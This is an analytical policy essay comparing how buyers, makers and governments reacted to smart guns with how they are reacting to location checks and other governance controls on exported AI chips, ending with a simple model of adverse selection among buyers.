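Supporters of gun control disagreed about smart guns as well. Everytown for Gun Safety, one of the largest such groups, said widespread use would be a "game-changer" for keeping guns from children and criminals. Daniel Webster, who directed the gun policy center at Johns Hopkins, told AFP that the argument for smart guns leaves out suicide by the person who bought the gun, the most common way that guns kill Americans.

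Premise's poll gives some support to the Violence Policy Center's worry about new owners. Premise asked the 2,000 non-owners in its sample whether they would be more likely to consider a gun that was less prone to misuse or that only its owner could fire. Twenty-eight percent said yes and another 24 percent said somewhat. Among those who had never owned a gun and did not want one, only 15 percent gave either answer. Smart guns would therefore mostly persuade people who were already open to buying. LodeStar planned to market its pistol to first-time buyers.

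When a first-time buyer chooses a smart gun, the household becomes safer if the buyer would otherwise have bought an ordinary gun, but probably more dangerous if the buyer would otherwise have had no gun. If owning a gun added 50 suicides by owners per million households each year, each household that bought a gun only because smart guns existed would cancel the benefit to two and a half families like the one with the teenager. This leaves out any lives the new gun saved in self-defense.

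Crifasi had a more practical objection. She thought replacing every gun in the country with a smart gun would improve public health, but that the new guns would take a very long time to spread. She preferred to work on getting higher-risk owners to lock up the guns they already had.

The gun industry shares the concern about storage. NSSF's *“Authorized User Recognition” (a.k.a. “Smart Gun”) Technology* warns that nothing is more dangerous than calling a gun "childproof," and that owners may leave loaded guns within reach because they trust the lock. Premise's results suggest that some owners would do this. When Premise asked people interested in smart guns what appealed to them most, 26 percent of the gun owners chose keeping children from hurting themselves, and another 26 percent chose answers about not needing a safe or lock.

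A smart gun in an open drawer is safer than an ordinary gun there, but it may be more dangerous than an ordinary gun in a safe, because the lock can fail or a child can find the ring that unlocks it. If Crifasi is right that careful owners are the most likely buyers, many smart guns would go to homes where the old gun was already kept in a safe. The lock would add little protection in those homes, and they could become less safe if the owners relied on it instead of the safe.

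## Smart guns on sale since the mandate was repealed

The people who answered those surveys had almost no chance to buy a smart gun. Biofire shipped its first pistols in August 2024, five years after New Jersey repealed its ban on ordinary handguns. By June 2026, three small companies were selling smart guns in the United States.

The 2019 repeal is a rough test of what had kept smart guns off the market. If it was mainly fear of the mandate, manufacturers should have come back, the protests should have faded, and people who wanted a smart gun should have bought one. The protests did fade, and a few startups entered the market. But the large manufacturers stayed out, and the startups do not publish their sales.

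### The law that replaced the ban

New Jersey's *NJ S101* (2019) replaced the ban with a duty on dealers. It also created a seven-member commission to write standards for smart guns and keep a roster of the models that meet them. Three members are state officials, and the governor appoints the other four: a pediatrician, someone from the gun trade or a gun-rights group, a gun control advocate, and an expert in radio tags or biometrics.

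Dealers have no new duties until the commission lists its first gun. Within 60 days of that, every dealer in the state must offer at least one listed model, display it where customers will see it and put up a sign explaining how it differs from an ordinary handgun. A dealer who runs out has 21 days to order another. The fine is up to $500 for a first offense and $1,000 for a second, and after a third the dealer loses its license for six months.

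This is still a trigger clause, but its consequences are much smaller. A sale in Ohio no longer has any effect in New Jersey, and even after a smart gun joins the roster, customers can buy a Glock instead. A gun owner in Newark therefore no longer has much reason to call a Maryland shop and object to its selling smart guns. The cost falls on New Jersey's dealers, who might each have to spend about $1,000 on a pistol that nobody buys.

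The gun lobby kept objecting after the duty became law. Mark Oliva of the NSSF called it unworkable, according to *N.J. Governor Signs Law to Require Firearm Retailers to Sell “Smart Guns”* in America's 1st Freedom, and NRA-ILA was still complaining about it in 2023.

### Four years to write nine standards

The state moved slowly. The law allowed six months for appointments, but Governor Murphy did not name the four public members until April 2021, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission* (2021). The commission began meeting in 2022 and adopted its standards on June 23, 2023, in a 44-minute video call. No member of the public attended, according to the New Jersey Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023). Nine years earlier, by contrast, a Maryland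 shop had received hundreds of calls in a day after news of a single smart gun.

The New Jersey Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) lists nine requirements. For example, a gun must be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by a stranger and must not go off when someone drops or mishandles it. None of the nine limits how often the gun may lock out its owner. The commission had looked for reliability standards that the industry already used and found only one, which covers rough handling. Under the requirements as written, a pistol that failed to recognize its owner one time in ten could qualify. Kopel had made much the same objection to the 2002 law. The commission could still address this in its testing rules, which it had not yet written.

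The ninth requirement matters most for the roster because nobody can submit a gun without the consent of its manufacturer or an authorized distributor or dealer. A month earlier, Biofire's founder, Kai Kloepfer, had told The Trace (2023) that there was "not a world where Biofire will be applying for inclusion." The Attorney General's office would not tell The Trace whether the commission could list his pistol without an application, but the ninth requirement largely settled that question in his favor.

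Kloepfer had little to gain from applying. New Jersey has more than 300 gun stores. If each bought one pistol at Biofire's starting price of $1,499, the company would take in about $450,000, less any discount to the stores. Applying would also annoy every dealer in the state, and Kloepfer thought Biofire was years away from being able to supply shops anyway. Loretta Weinberg, who wrote both laws, told The Trace that she would expect manufacturers to care more about making a good product than about whether stores had to sell it.

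After adopting the standards, the commission still had to design its tests and an application form, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023). In April 2025 the commission's web page, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, still described it as "creating a process" for listing guns. In an August 2026 summary of the law, the gun control group Giffords wrote as if no gun had yet been listed. No gun appears to have reached the roster by late 2026, so the duty on dealers has probably never taken effect.

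### The three pistols

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board decides which handguns dealers in the state may sell, and the reports on smart guns it publishes every July are the best public record of the market. The table is based mostly on its 2026 report, *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology*.

| Pistol | How it recognizes the user | Price in 2026 | Where it is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | Company website |
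| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint or PIN | $995 | Company website |
| Free State Sentry | Radio ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | A few partner dealers |

Biofire's pistol has no mechanical link between the trigger and the firing pin. Pulling the trigger sends a signal, and the electronics fire the gun only if they recognize the person holding it. A thief therefore can't turn it into an ordinary pistol by removing a lock. The gun has no radio, which addresses the fear that someone could track it or switch it off remotely. In April 2023 a prototype twice failed to fire in front of a Reuters reporter, according to Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US*. Kloepfer blamed the mechanical parts, not the electronics, but either kind of failure would endanger an owner who needed the gun for self-defense.

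The Maryland Handgun Roster Board approved the pistol in December 2024, but some members had doubts. When they asked whether outsiders had tested its security and reliability, Biofire could not or would not provide any results, according to the board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025). They also worried that a hacker might make it fire automatically, and that police could not test-fire one seized as evidence. The pistol is large and heavy, and Biofire sold no holster for it, so it is suited to being kept by the bed rather than carried.

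Lodestar, known until recently as LodeStar Works, took longer. It had planned to sell a pistol in 2022, and by mid-2025 the Maryland board suspected that it had given up. In March 2026 it launched the LNK9, which can store up to 50 users' fingerprints, according to *Lodestar’s Fingerprint-Activated LNK9 Handgun Boosts Security without Compromising Privacy* (2026). The company recommends charging the gun every day. In July Lodestar opened a headquarters and factory in Tennessee, as announced in The Women's Outdoor News' *Lodestar Technology® and Chattanooga Area Chamber of Commerce to Celebrate Grand Opening*.

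Maryland's board unanimously approved the LNK9 on June 3, 2026, according to minutes published with the Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting*. The NRA's representative on the board attended, as did Cassandra Crifasi, who ran the 2019 survey of gun owners. At the same meeting, the board approved a pistol from Engage Armament, the shop that had dropped the iP1 in 2014.

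Free State Firearms, a Kansas company formerly called SmartGunz, sells the Sentry, a pistol that works only near a ring on the user's finger. In April 2026 the company announced that the sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, which has fewer than 3,000 residents, was using the pistol while transporting prisoners. The sheriff's office is the only police customer that the Maryland board mentions.

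### Where the protests went

These guns don't seem to have drawn the backlash that the iP1 did. *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023), in the gun dealers' trade magazine SHOT Business, was an ordinary product notice. GunsAmerica's *Smart Gun* page lists an article from the NSSF's 2025 trade show in which readers were asked whether they were going to buy Biofire's pistol. Lodestar's launch got similar coverage. No death threats have been reported against anyone selling the three guns.

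Some hostility remains. Lodestar pays for promotion on a website for women who hunt and shoot, and The Women's Outdoor News' *LNK9* reported hateful comments and the loss of a few hundred followers on social media. This is much milder than the backlash against Andy Raymond, who spent a night in his shop surrounded by rifles.

The change in the law is one likely reason for the calm. Another is that protesters have fewer shops to pressure. Biofire sells only through its own website. A buyer in another state has to collect the pistol from a local licensed dealer, but that dealer doesn't have to stock, display or recommend it. Opponents can complain to Biofire, but they can't threaten to buy their ammunition elsewhere, because Biofire has no other business to lose.

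Free State's dealers are a better test, since they do have regular customers. The first was a shop in Ottawa, Kansas, which offered the Sentry for $3,495 in 2025. Free State had added others by 2026. If gun owners were as angry as they were in 2014, these shops should have heard from them. But the Sentry has had so little publicity that many people who would object may not know about it.

Biofire has also worked hard to reassure gun owners. Kloepfer (2025) told a Massachusetts commission in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* that the company opposes any law requiring people to buy or sell smart guns, including New Jersey's requirement for dealers. He called a mandate a "de facto gun ban," the phrase the NRA's chief lobbyist had used in 2002. He acknowledged that a mandate would give his company a captive market, but Biofire couldn't supply a whole state, and its customers often told him they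 feared that politicians would use smart guns to restrict other guns. Losing their trust could cost him more than a mandate would bring in. He asked instead for tax credits, rebates and storage laws that recognize smart guns.

### How the industry voted in Massachusetts

Kloepfer was speaking to a 13-member commission that the Massachusetts legislature had set up to study smart guns and microstamping. In microstamping, a gun's firing pin marks each cartridge case with a code so that police can trace the gun. One commissioner represented the NSSF, and the Republican leader of each chamber appointed one other commissioner. On July 29, 2025, the commission voted on three proposals, with one member abstaining each time. The legislature published how each member voted.

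| Proposal | For | Against | NSSF and Republican appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales tax on smart guns for five years | 10 | 2 | All for |
| The same, but only for buyers who trade in an ordinary gun | 7 | 5 | All against |
| Microstamping on newly registered semiautomatic handguns, once the state finds it workable | 9 | 3 | All against |

These votes are better evidence than the industry's press releases, because the NSSF's member was voting to make a new competitor's product cheaper for customers. The concession was small, since the exemption would save the buyer of a $1,499 pistol about $94 at the state's 6.25 percent sales tax. Still, if the industry had wanted to keep smart guns out of shops, the member could have voted no.

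The trade-in vote shows that compulsion was not the only concern. The three members voted against the trade-in even though it was voluntary, presumably because it used a discount on smart guns to reduce the number of ordinary ones. Opposition to microstamping is harder to interpret, because that proposal was a mandate but microstamping also helps the police more than the owner, and the industry might have objected for that reason alone.

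Two Democratic senators, John Keenan and Lydia Edwards, cast the only two votes against the plain tax exemption. Both also voted for microstamping. On this commission, at least, the gun industry supported voluntary smart guns more than some supporters of gun control did.

### Whether the repeal brought the guns to market

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board wrote in its 2026 report that for years it had almost nothing to report about smart guns, until around the time New Jersey repealed its smart-gun mandate. The Board saw this as evidence for Biofire's claim that mandates hold the technology back.

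The dates only loosely fit the idea that repealing the mandate brought smart guns to market. Kloepfer had worked on smart guns since about 2012 and founded Biofire in 2016. Lodestar was four years old in January 2022, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Smart guns finally arriving in U.S., seeking to shake up firearms market* (2022), so it began around 2018. Both companies therefore started while the mandate was still law. The first customers received their pistols five years after the repeal, which is about when one would expect a hard engineering project begun in the mid-2010s to deliver, regardless of the repeal.

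Raising money was another obstacle. Kloepfer blames the old law for scaring investors away, but Trae Stephens, a Founders Fund partner who later backed him, had called smart guns uninvestable because bringing one to market would take "multiple miracles." Stephens changed his mind after seeing Biofire's technology, according to Biometric Update, and in the announcement of a $14 million investment in November 2022 he credited the company's team, not the repeal. By April 2025 Biofire had raised over $50 million. Sensors had also improved, since smartphone makers had spent a decade making fingerprint and face readers smaller and cheaper.

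The strongest evidence against the board's view is the absence of the large manufacturers. Colt, Remington and FN all worked on smart guns at some point, and none appears to have resumed since 2019. Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that a smart gun costs four times as much to make as an ordinary one, which discourages other companies. That ratio may apply mainly to his own design. If an ordinary pistol costs $250 to make, a smart gun would cost $1,000, slightly more than Lodestar charges for an LNK9. But even a much smaller difference could discourage a company that already sells plenty of ordinary pistols.

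The repeal probably mattered most at the final step, selling the gun. If the ban had still been law in August 2024, Biofire's pistol might well have met New Jersey's definition, and delivering one to a dealer for a customer to collect could have started the countdown. Gun owners would have had the same reason to call dealers as in 2014, and more to fear because the gun was better. Kloepfer might have gone ahead anyway, but with far more trouble and perhaps without some of his investors. The ban therefore helps explain why nobody could sell a smart gun quietly, but explains little about why a good one took so long to build.

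### How many people are buying

None of the three companies had disclosed its sales by mid-2026. Biofire's "thousands" of deposits are the best sign of demand. If 5,000 people paid a deposit and all of them bought the $1,499 version, the company would take in about $7.5 million, a small part of what investors have put in. Those 5,000 guns would also be well under 1 percent of the handguns Americans buy in a year.

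The rest of the evidence also points to a small market. Maryland's board called sales "niche." The cheapest Sentry cost $3,495 in 2025 and $1,895 a year later. Free State may have added a plainer version, but that is rarely a company's first move when it has more orders than it can fill. Lodestar's factory shows only that the company expects customers.

It is too early to call the guns a failure. Biofire planned to reach full production only in 2025, and the LNK9, the first of the three priced close to a good ordinary pistol, went on sale in 2026. Many buyers may be waiting for others to find out whether the guns work, and no independent laboratory has published results showing whether they do. Some also still fear new mandates. Biometric Update mentioned both worries when it covered Lodestar's launch, seven years after the repeal.

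Still, anyone who wants a smart gun can now order one without a shop owner risking his business. No public evidence so far suggests that many people had been waiting to buy one. The large manufacturers would have a strong reason to make smart guns if Biofire or Lodestar were taking many of their customers, and as of June 2026 none had announced plans to do so.

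## How makers, buyers and governments have reacted to controls on AI chips

Gun buyers can now choose whether to buy a smart gun, but buyers of AI chips have had almost no chance to make a similar choice about governance features. Nvidia announced its first broad requirement for location checks on November 30, 2026, without a start date, while Congress was still finishing a bill on the subject. Most reactions so far are therefore statements by makers and orders from governments. The largest known drop in purchases came in China, after Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that had no known governance feature.

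### Kill switches, before there was a bill

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a product remotely. In February 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed whether regulators should be able to disable AI chips this way, and warned that criminals might learn to use the same mechanism. A month earlier, CNAS had argued that controls on chips did not have to involve back doors, which are hidden ways into a system.

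Foreign buyers had another reason to worry, because the US government might use a remote shutdown switch during a trade dispute. Offline licensing raises this problem directly because a chip stops working if its license expires, but a location check cannot disable a chip. Much of the later argument was about whether accepting location checks would lead to remote shutdown.

### The Chip Security Act of May 2025

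The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* dates from May 8, 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later and led it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Export license holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

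This first text did not require a kill switch, but it didn't rule one out. Commerce would have had a year to study further controls, including workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It would then have had to require any controls it found appropriate within another two years. A foreign buyer could reasonably have read the location check as a first step toward such controls.

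### China summons Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration had blocked sales in April and agreed to let them resume only in July. In its notice, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

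Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a longer reply published on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws. He argued that a secret way in is a weakness anyone might exploit, and that building one into chips would damage trust in American technology.

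Reber did accept features such as finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. His position allowed for the optional monitoring software Nvidia announced four months later.

No public evidence of a back door in the H20 has emerged. The Chip Security Act was only a bill, and it would not have applied to chips already sold. But an outsider can't easily prove that a complex chip has no back door, so Nvidia's denial was unlikely to convince a government that already distrusted the United States.

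### What Chinese buyers wanted and what officials told them

Chinese companies seem to have wanted the H20. Two days before the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more from its manufacturer, TSMC, because demand in China was strong.

In August, according to Bloomberg, Chinese officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government or national security work. The officials asked some companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips, and whether they had found security problems in the H20. In early September, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were still keen to buy Nvidia's chips.

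Nvidia's H20 sales still fell by about 99 percent, from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October, although the US ban between April and July had already interrupted the trade. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said geopolitics and growing competition in China had kept large orders from arriving.

In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had also told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese processors were now as good as the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed into China.

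In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow exports of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's computing power, in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales. Beijing then partly changed course. In late January 2026 Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

### Fear of controls or support for Chinese chips

Support for domestic chipmakers explains Beijing's decisions better than fear of back doors does. Officials discouraged imports of Nvidia's H20, which Chinese companies could nearly match, but allowed some imports of the far stronger H200, for which they had no close substitute in large numbers. It is hard to see why Beijing would have approved the H200 if back doors had been its main worry. By January Nvidia had also announced software that could locate its chips, so officials had more reason to fear tracking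 than they had in July.

Security probably mattered too, for a narrower set of uses. The warnings about the H20 were strongest for government work, while the approved H200 buyers were private internet companies. A government that sincerely feared remote access might well treat the two differently. Pride may also have mattered. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials felt insulted when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

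On this evidence, industrial policy accounts for most of the lost sales and fear of controls for a smaller part. The proposed tracking law still did some damage, because it gave Chinese officials a public argument against a product they had other reasons to discourage. They could make that argument without the bill passing or anyone finding the feature in a chip.

The H200 approvals did not restore Nvidia's market in China. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Less advanced chips had still brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

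### How the bill softened

Lawmakers began to loosen the Chip Security Act as early as July 2025, when a U.S. House of Representatives draft listed periodic on-site audits as a way to comply. The most complete later text is the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in late June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
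|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| How to comply | Location verification | Audits, attestations, location signals or another method Commerce accepts |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study changing how illegally acquired chips work | Commerce is not directed to require kill switches or geofencing |
| Hardware changes | No limit | Commerce is not directed to require them for location checks |
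| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules harm US competitiveness and other conditions hold |

Under the newer text, an exported chip needs a reliable way to show whether anyone has diverted it to a "destination of concern," a term that covers China and other countries under a US arms embargo. One method is an audit, in which someone visits the data center and counts the chips. A second is an attestation, a formal statement that all the chips are accounted for. The attestation can come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization the Commerce Department trusts, but an American company must keep secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. The third method is the exchange of timed signals with a trusted server, using only software or firmware.

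Commerce could require different methods in different regions and from different companies. An American cloud company might only have to vouch for the chips in its Malaysian data center, while a Malaysian rival had to run location checks or let inspectors in. The law would not cover chips inside the United States or chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

The clause about kill switches does not forbid Commerce to require them. It states only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) Another clause preserves the department's other export-control powers. Still, the text no longer includes the explicit study of ways to alter smuggled chips or the study of workload verification, so a suspicious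 buyer would have less to cite than in 2025.

The waiver is the clearest sign that lawmakers took the risk of driving customers away seriously. The Commerce Department would have to compare American chips with foreign ones every year. It could suspend the rules if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before suspending them.

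The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group for American chipmakers, opposed the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post critical of the newer version, assumes that pressure from the SIA lengthened the deadlines. That is a guess, but most of the changes address complaints a chipmaker would probably make about cost, redesigns and lost sales. Huizenga also acknowledged that the bill had benefited from industry feedback.

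Rehman objected that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler with advance notice could prepare for them, much as the one in CNAS's Malaysian case did. Rehman also objected that the deadlines are long for a technology that changes so fast. If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would owe Congress its first report in late July 2027, draft rules in late September and a final rule by the end of that year. Any stronger mechanisms from the first follow-up study might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

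### From the committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the chip security bill on March 26, 2026. The week before, federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the case added urgency to the bill. FDD Action, a group that lobbies for hawkish foreign policy, had urged members to vote yes in its *Action Alert* (2026).

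The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. Both the congressional action record, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, and Huizenga's press release, *UNANIMOUS*, give this count. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, which the committee may have held before the recorded one. The vote is easy to confuse with the same committee's January vote on a different chip bill, on export licenses, which passed 42 to 2 with one member voting present, according to Roll Call (2026).

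In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Republican leaders described the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage and part of President Trump's plan for AI. No member voted to protect buyers from a location check.

In July lawmakers moved to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, MeriTalk reported, but the Senate's version stalled.

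Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the White House that fall to remove or soften the bill's China provisions, according to Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Mills names one provision, the AI Overwatch Act, which would directly reduce the companies' sales. It is less clear how hard they were fighting location checks by then.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted its military spending.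 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text but expected to within days. According to Faisal's summary, Commerce would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring," so the choice between signals and audits appears to remain in the bill. If the AI Overwatch Act also passes, the Chip Security Act will matter mostly to buyers outside China, because Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips even with a location check.

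### Nvidia makes its software compulsory

Nvidia's position on tracking changed considerably in 16 months. Its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, at first fitted Reber's distinction because customers could decline it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia promoted the software in May 2026 as a way for customers to view their GPUs around the world, monitor their health and check cryptographically that nobody had altered them.

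According to a summary by Newsroom America, Foster, the Democrat behind the House bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately called the bill's tracking requirements technically doable while the industry opposed them. Foster had a reason to publicize this, since he wanted the bill to pass. But his account is easy to believe because Nvidia was already offering software that estimated a chip's location. Even if the account is true, Nvidia wasn't necessarily being dishonest, since a company can consider something feasible and still think it bad for business.

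Before the November announcement, Nvidia had reportedly begun to require cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to get official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 it extended monitoring to all "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialize in buying GPUs and renting them out. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department can audit where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there.

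Political pressure explains the timing of the announcement better than customer demand does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November over a national security scandal. The board had reinstated him a week before the announcement, and he was due to testify to the Senate three days after it. At that hearing he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

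The check is also fairly coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the check can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait, and it can't detect a chip's move to another building in the same city.

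The requirement is still milder than what Reber rejected in 2025, because Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring tool and the announcement described no way for Nvidia to turn off a customer's chips. But the owner no longer decides whether to be located, and Reber had considered the phone features acceptable because they left that choice to the owner.

### What customers have said

Richard Rudometkin has given the most direct public reaction. He runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get his customers approved for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

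Rudometkin was much less happy about a Commerce Department rule issued two weeks earlier. It requires licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't buy. He called it "another hurdle" and worried about vilifying a whole region. His customers had already passed background checks and now faced another layer of compliance. So the only seller on record objected to paperwork and delay, and was willing to accept a location check to avoid them.

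Suppose a neocloud rents out 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each. Every day it waits for a license costs it up to $480,000 in lost rent. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free, so the neocloud should accept it if that shortens the wait by even a day or two, unless the neocloud or its clients have a strong reason to hide where the chips are. These figures are invented, and Nvidia has not said that using the software will speed up any license.

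Rudometkin is one reseller, and he spoke on the day of the announcement. He may have been careful about what he told a reporter, because he depends on Nvidia for products and on Commerce for licenses. The neoclouds that must install the software, and the companies that rent from them, may feel differently.

The monitoring software already covers 100,000 GPUs, so some customers don't mind it. But that is a small share of the millions of data center GPUs Nvidia sells each year, and these customers may have signed up to find faulty hardware rather than to prove where their chips are.

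### Whether controls lose customers or win them

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have argued that export controls in general encourage foreign companies to redesign their products without American parts. The American suppliers then lose revenue that would have paid for research, and their foreign rivals gain it. Governance features could add to this effect. A buyer who fears that the US government will later turn a location check into a way to shut the chip off might pay more, or accept a slower chip, to avoid that risk.

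Governance features can drive buyers away only if another supplier sells chips without them. Switching from Nvidia to AMD would not help, because the Chip Security Act would cover both. The obvious alternative is Huawei, but its chips are slower and scarcer, and software written for Nvidia's chips needs extra work to run on them. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could violate US export rules. The argument that buyers will switch is therefore weak for most buyers today, though it would become stronger if Chinese suppliers caught up. It is already strong for Chinese buyers, but the H20 episode suggests that their own government's orders and American bans matter far more to them than any feature on the chip.

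Supporters of the bill expect it to increase exports. Officials restrict sales to countries such as Malaysia partly because they can't tell what happens to the chips afterward. If they could check on the chips, they might approve more and larger shipments. The 2025 bill predicted "increased flexibility in export controls," and the 2026 text has Commerce recommend where it could relax the rules for chips with security mechanisms. Rudometkin's answer is consistent with this expectation, since he would adopt the software in exchange for approvals.

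Neither version requires Commerce to relax any restrictions. A buyer could install the software, pass every check and still wait just as long for a license. In November, Commerce issued a rule adding restrictions for five countries, the same month Nvidia reported that more than 100,000 GPUs were being monitored. If verification doesn't speed up approvals, buyers will see it only as one more condition.

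No purchase data yet show that a governance feature has driven buyers away from American suppliers or increased sales. The fall in H20 sales is the closest thing to a boycott, but it came after officials discouraged purchases, and it involved a feature that nobody has shown to exist.

Nvidia's total sales are a poor measure of such an effect at the moment, because customers want more chips than it can supply. It now requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their own customers before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relays a report by The Information. It can also take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. If one neocloud refused these terms, another would buy its share and Nvidia's revenue would hardly change. The November requirement does not cover American cloud companies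 operating abroad, so once it takes effect, comparing their orders with those of foreign neoclouds in the same countries will be a better test.

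## Which causes of the smart-gun backlash are present for AI chips

There are no sales figures yet on how buyers react to governed AI chips, but the smart-gun record can help predict it. Resistance to smart guns had several causes, and some are much weaker in the chip market. Gun owners who disliked smart guns could buy an ordinary gun that was cheaper and often better, while most buyers who dislike a governed Nvidia chip have no comparable alternative. However, owners have more reason to object to a governed chip, because it restricts what they can do themselves, while a smart gun restricts unauthorized users.

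### Who buys a product with a usage control

A simple model helps to weigh these causes against each other. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a product with a usage control and the best alternative without one. The buyer takes the controlled product if

*A* > *v* + *p*

where *A* is the controlled product's advantage, *v* is the buyer's aversion to the control, and *p* is any penalty that other people impose for choosing it. The advantage is how much more the controlled product is worth to the buyer, leaving aside any dislike of the control. It can be negative. All three can be percentages of the price, so a buyer with an aversion of 5 would pay 5 percent more to avoid the control.

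Suppose 100 buyers each buy the same amount. Eighty are ordinary buyers with an aversion of 5. The other 20 are risky buyers, whose use most needs oversight, and their aversion is 40 because the control could expose or stop them.

| Advantage | Penalty | Ordinary buyers who stay | Risky buyers who stay | Share of the market covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
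| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the advantage is 30 and there is no penalty, a regulator could truthfully report that 80 percent of the market has the control, even though every risky buyer has gone elsewhere. This is the most extreme form of adverse selection, and total sales figures would not show it.

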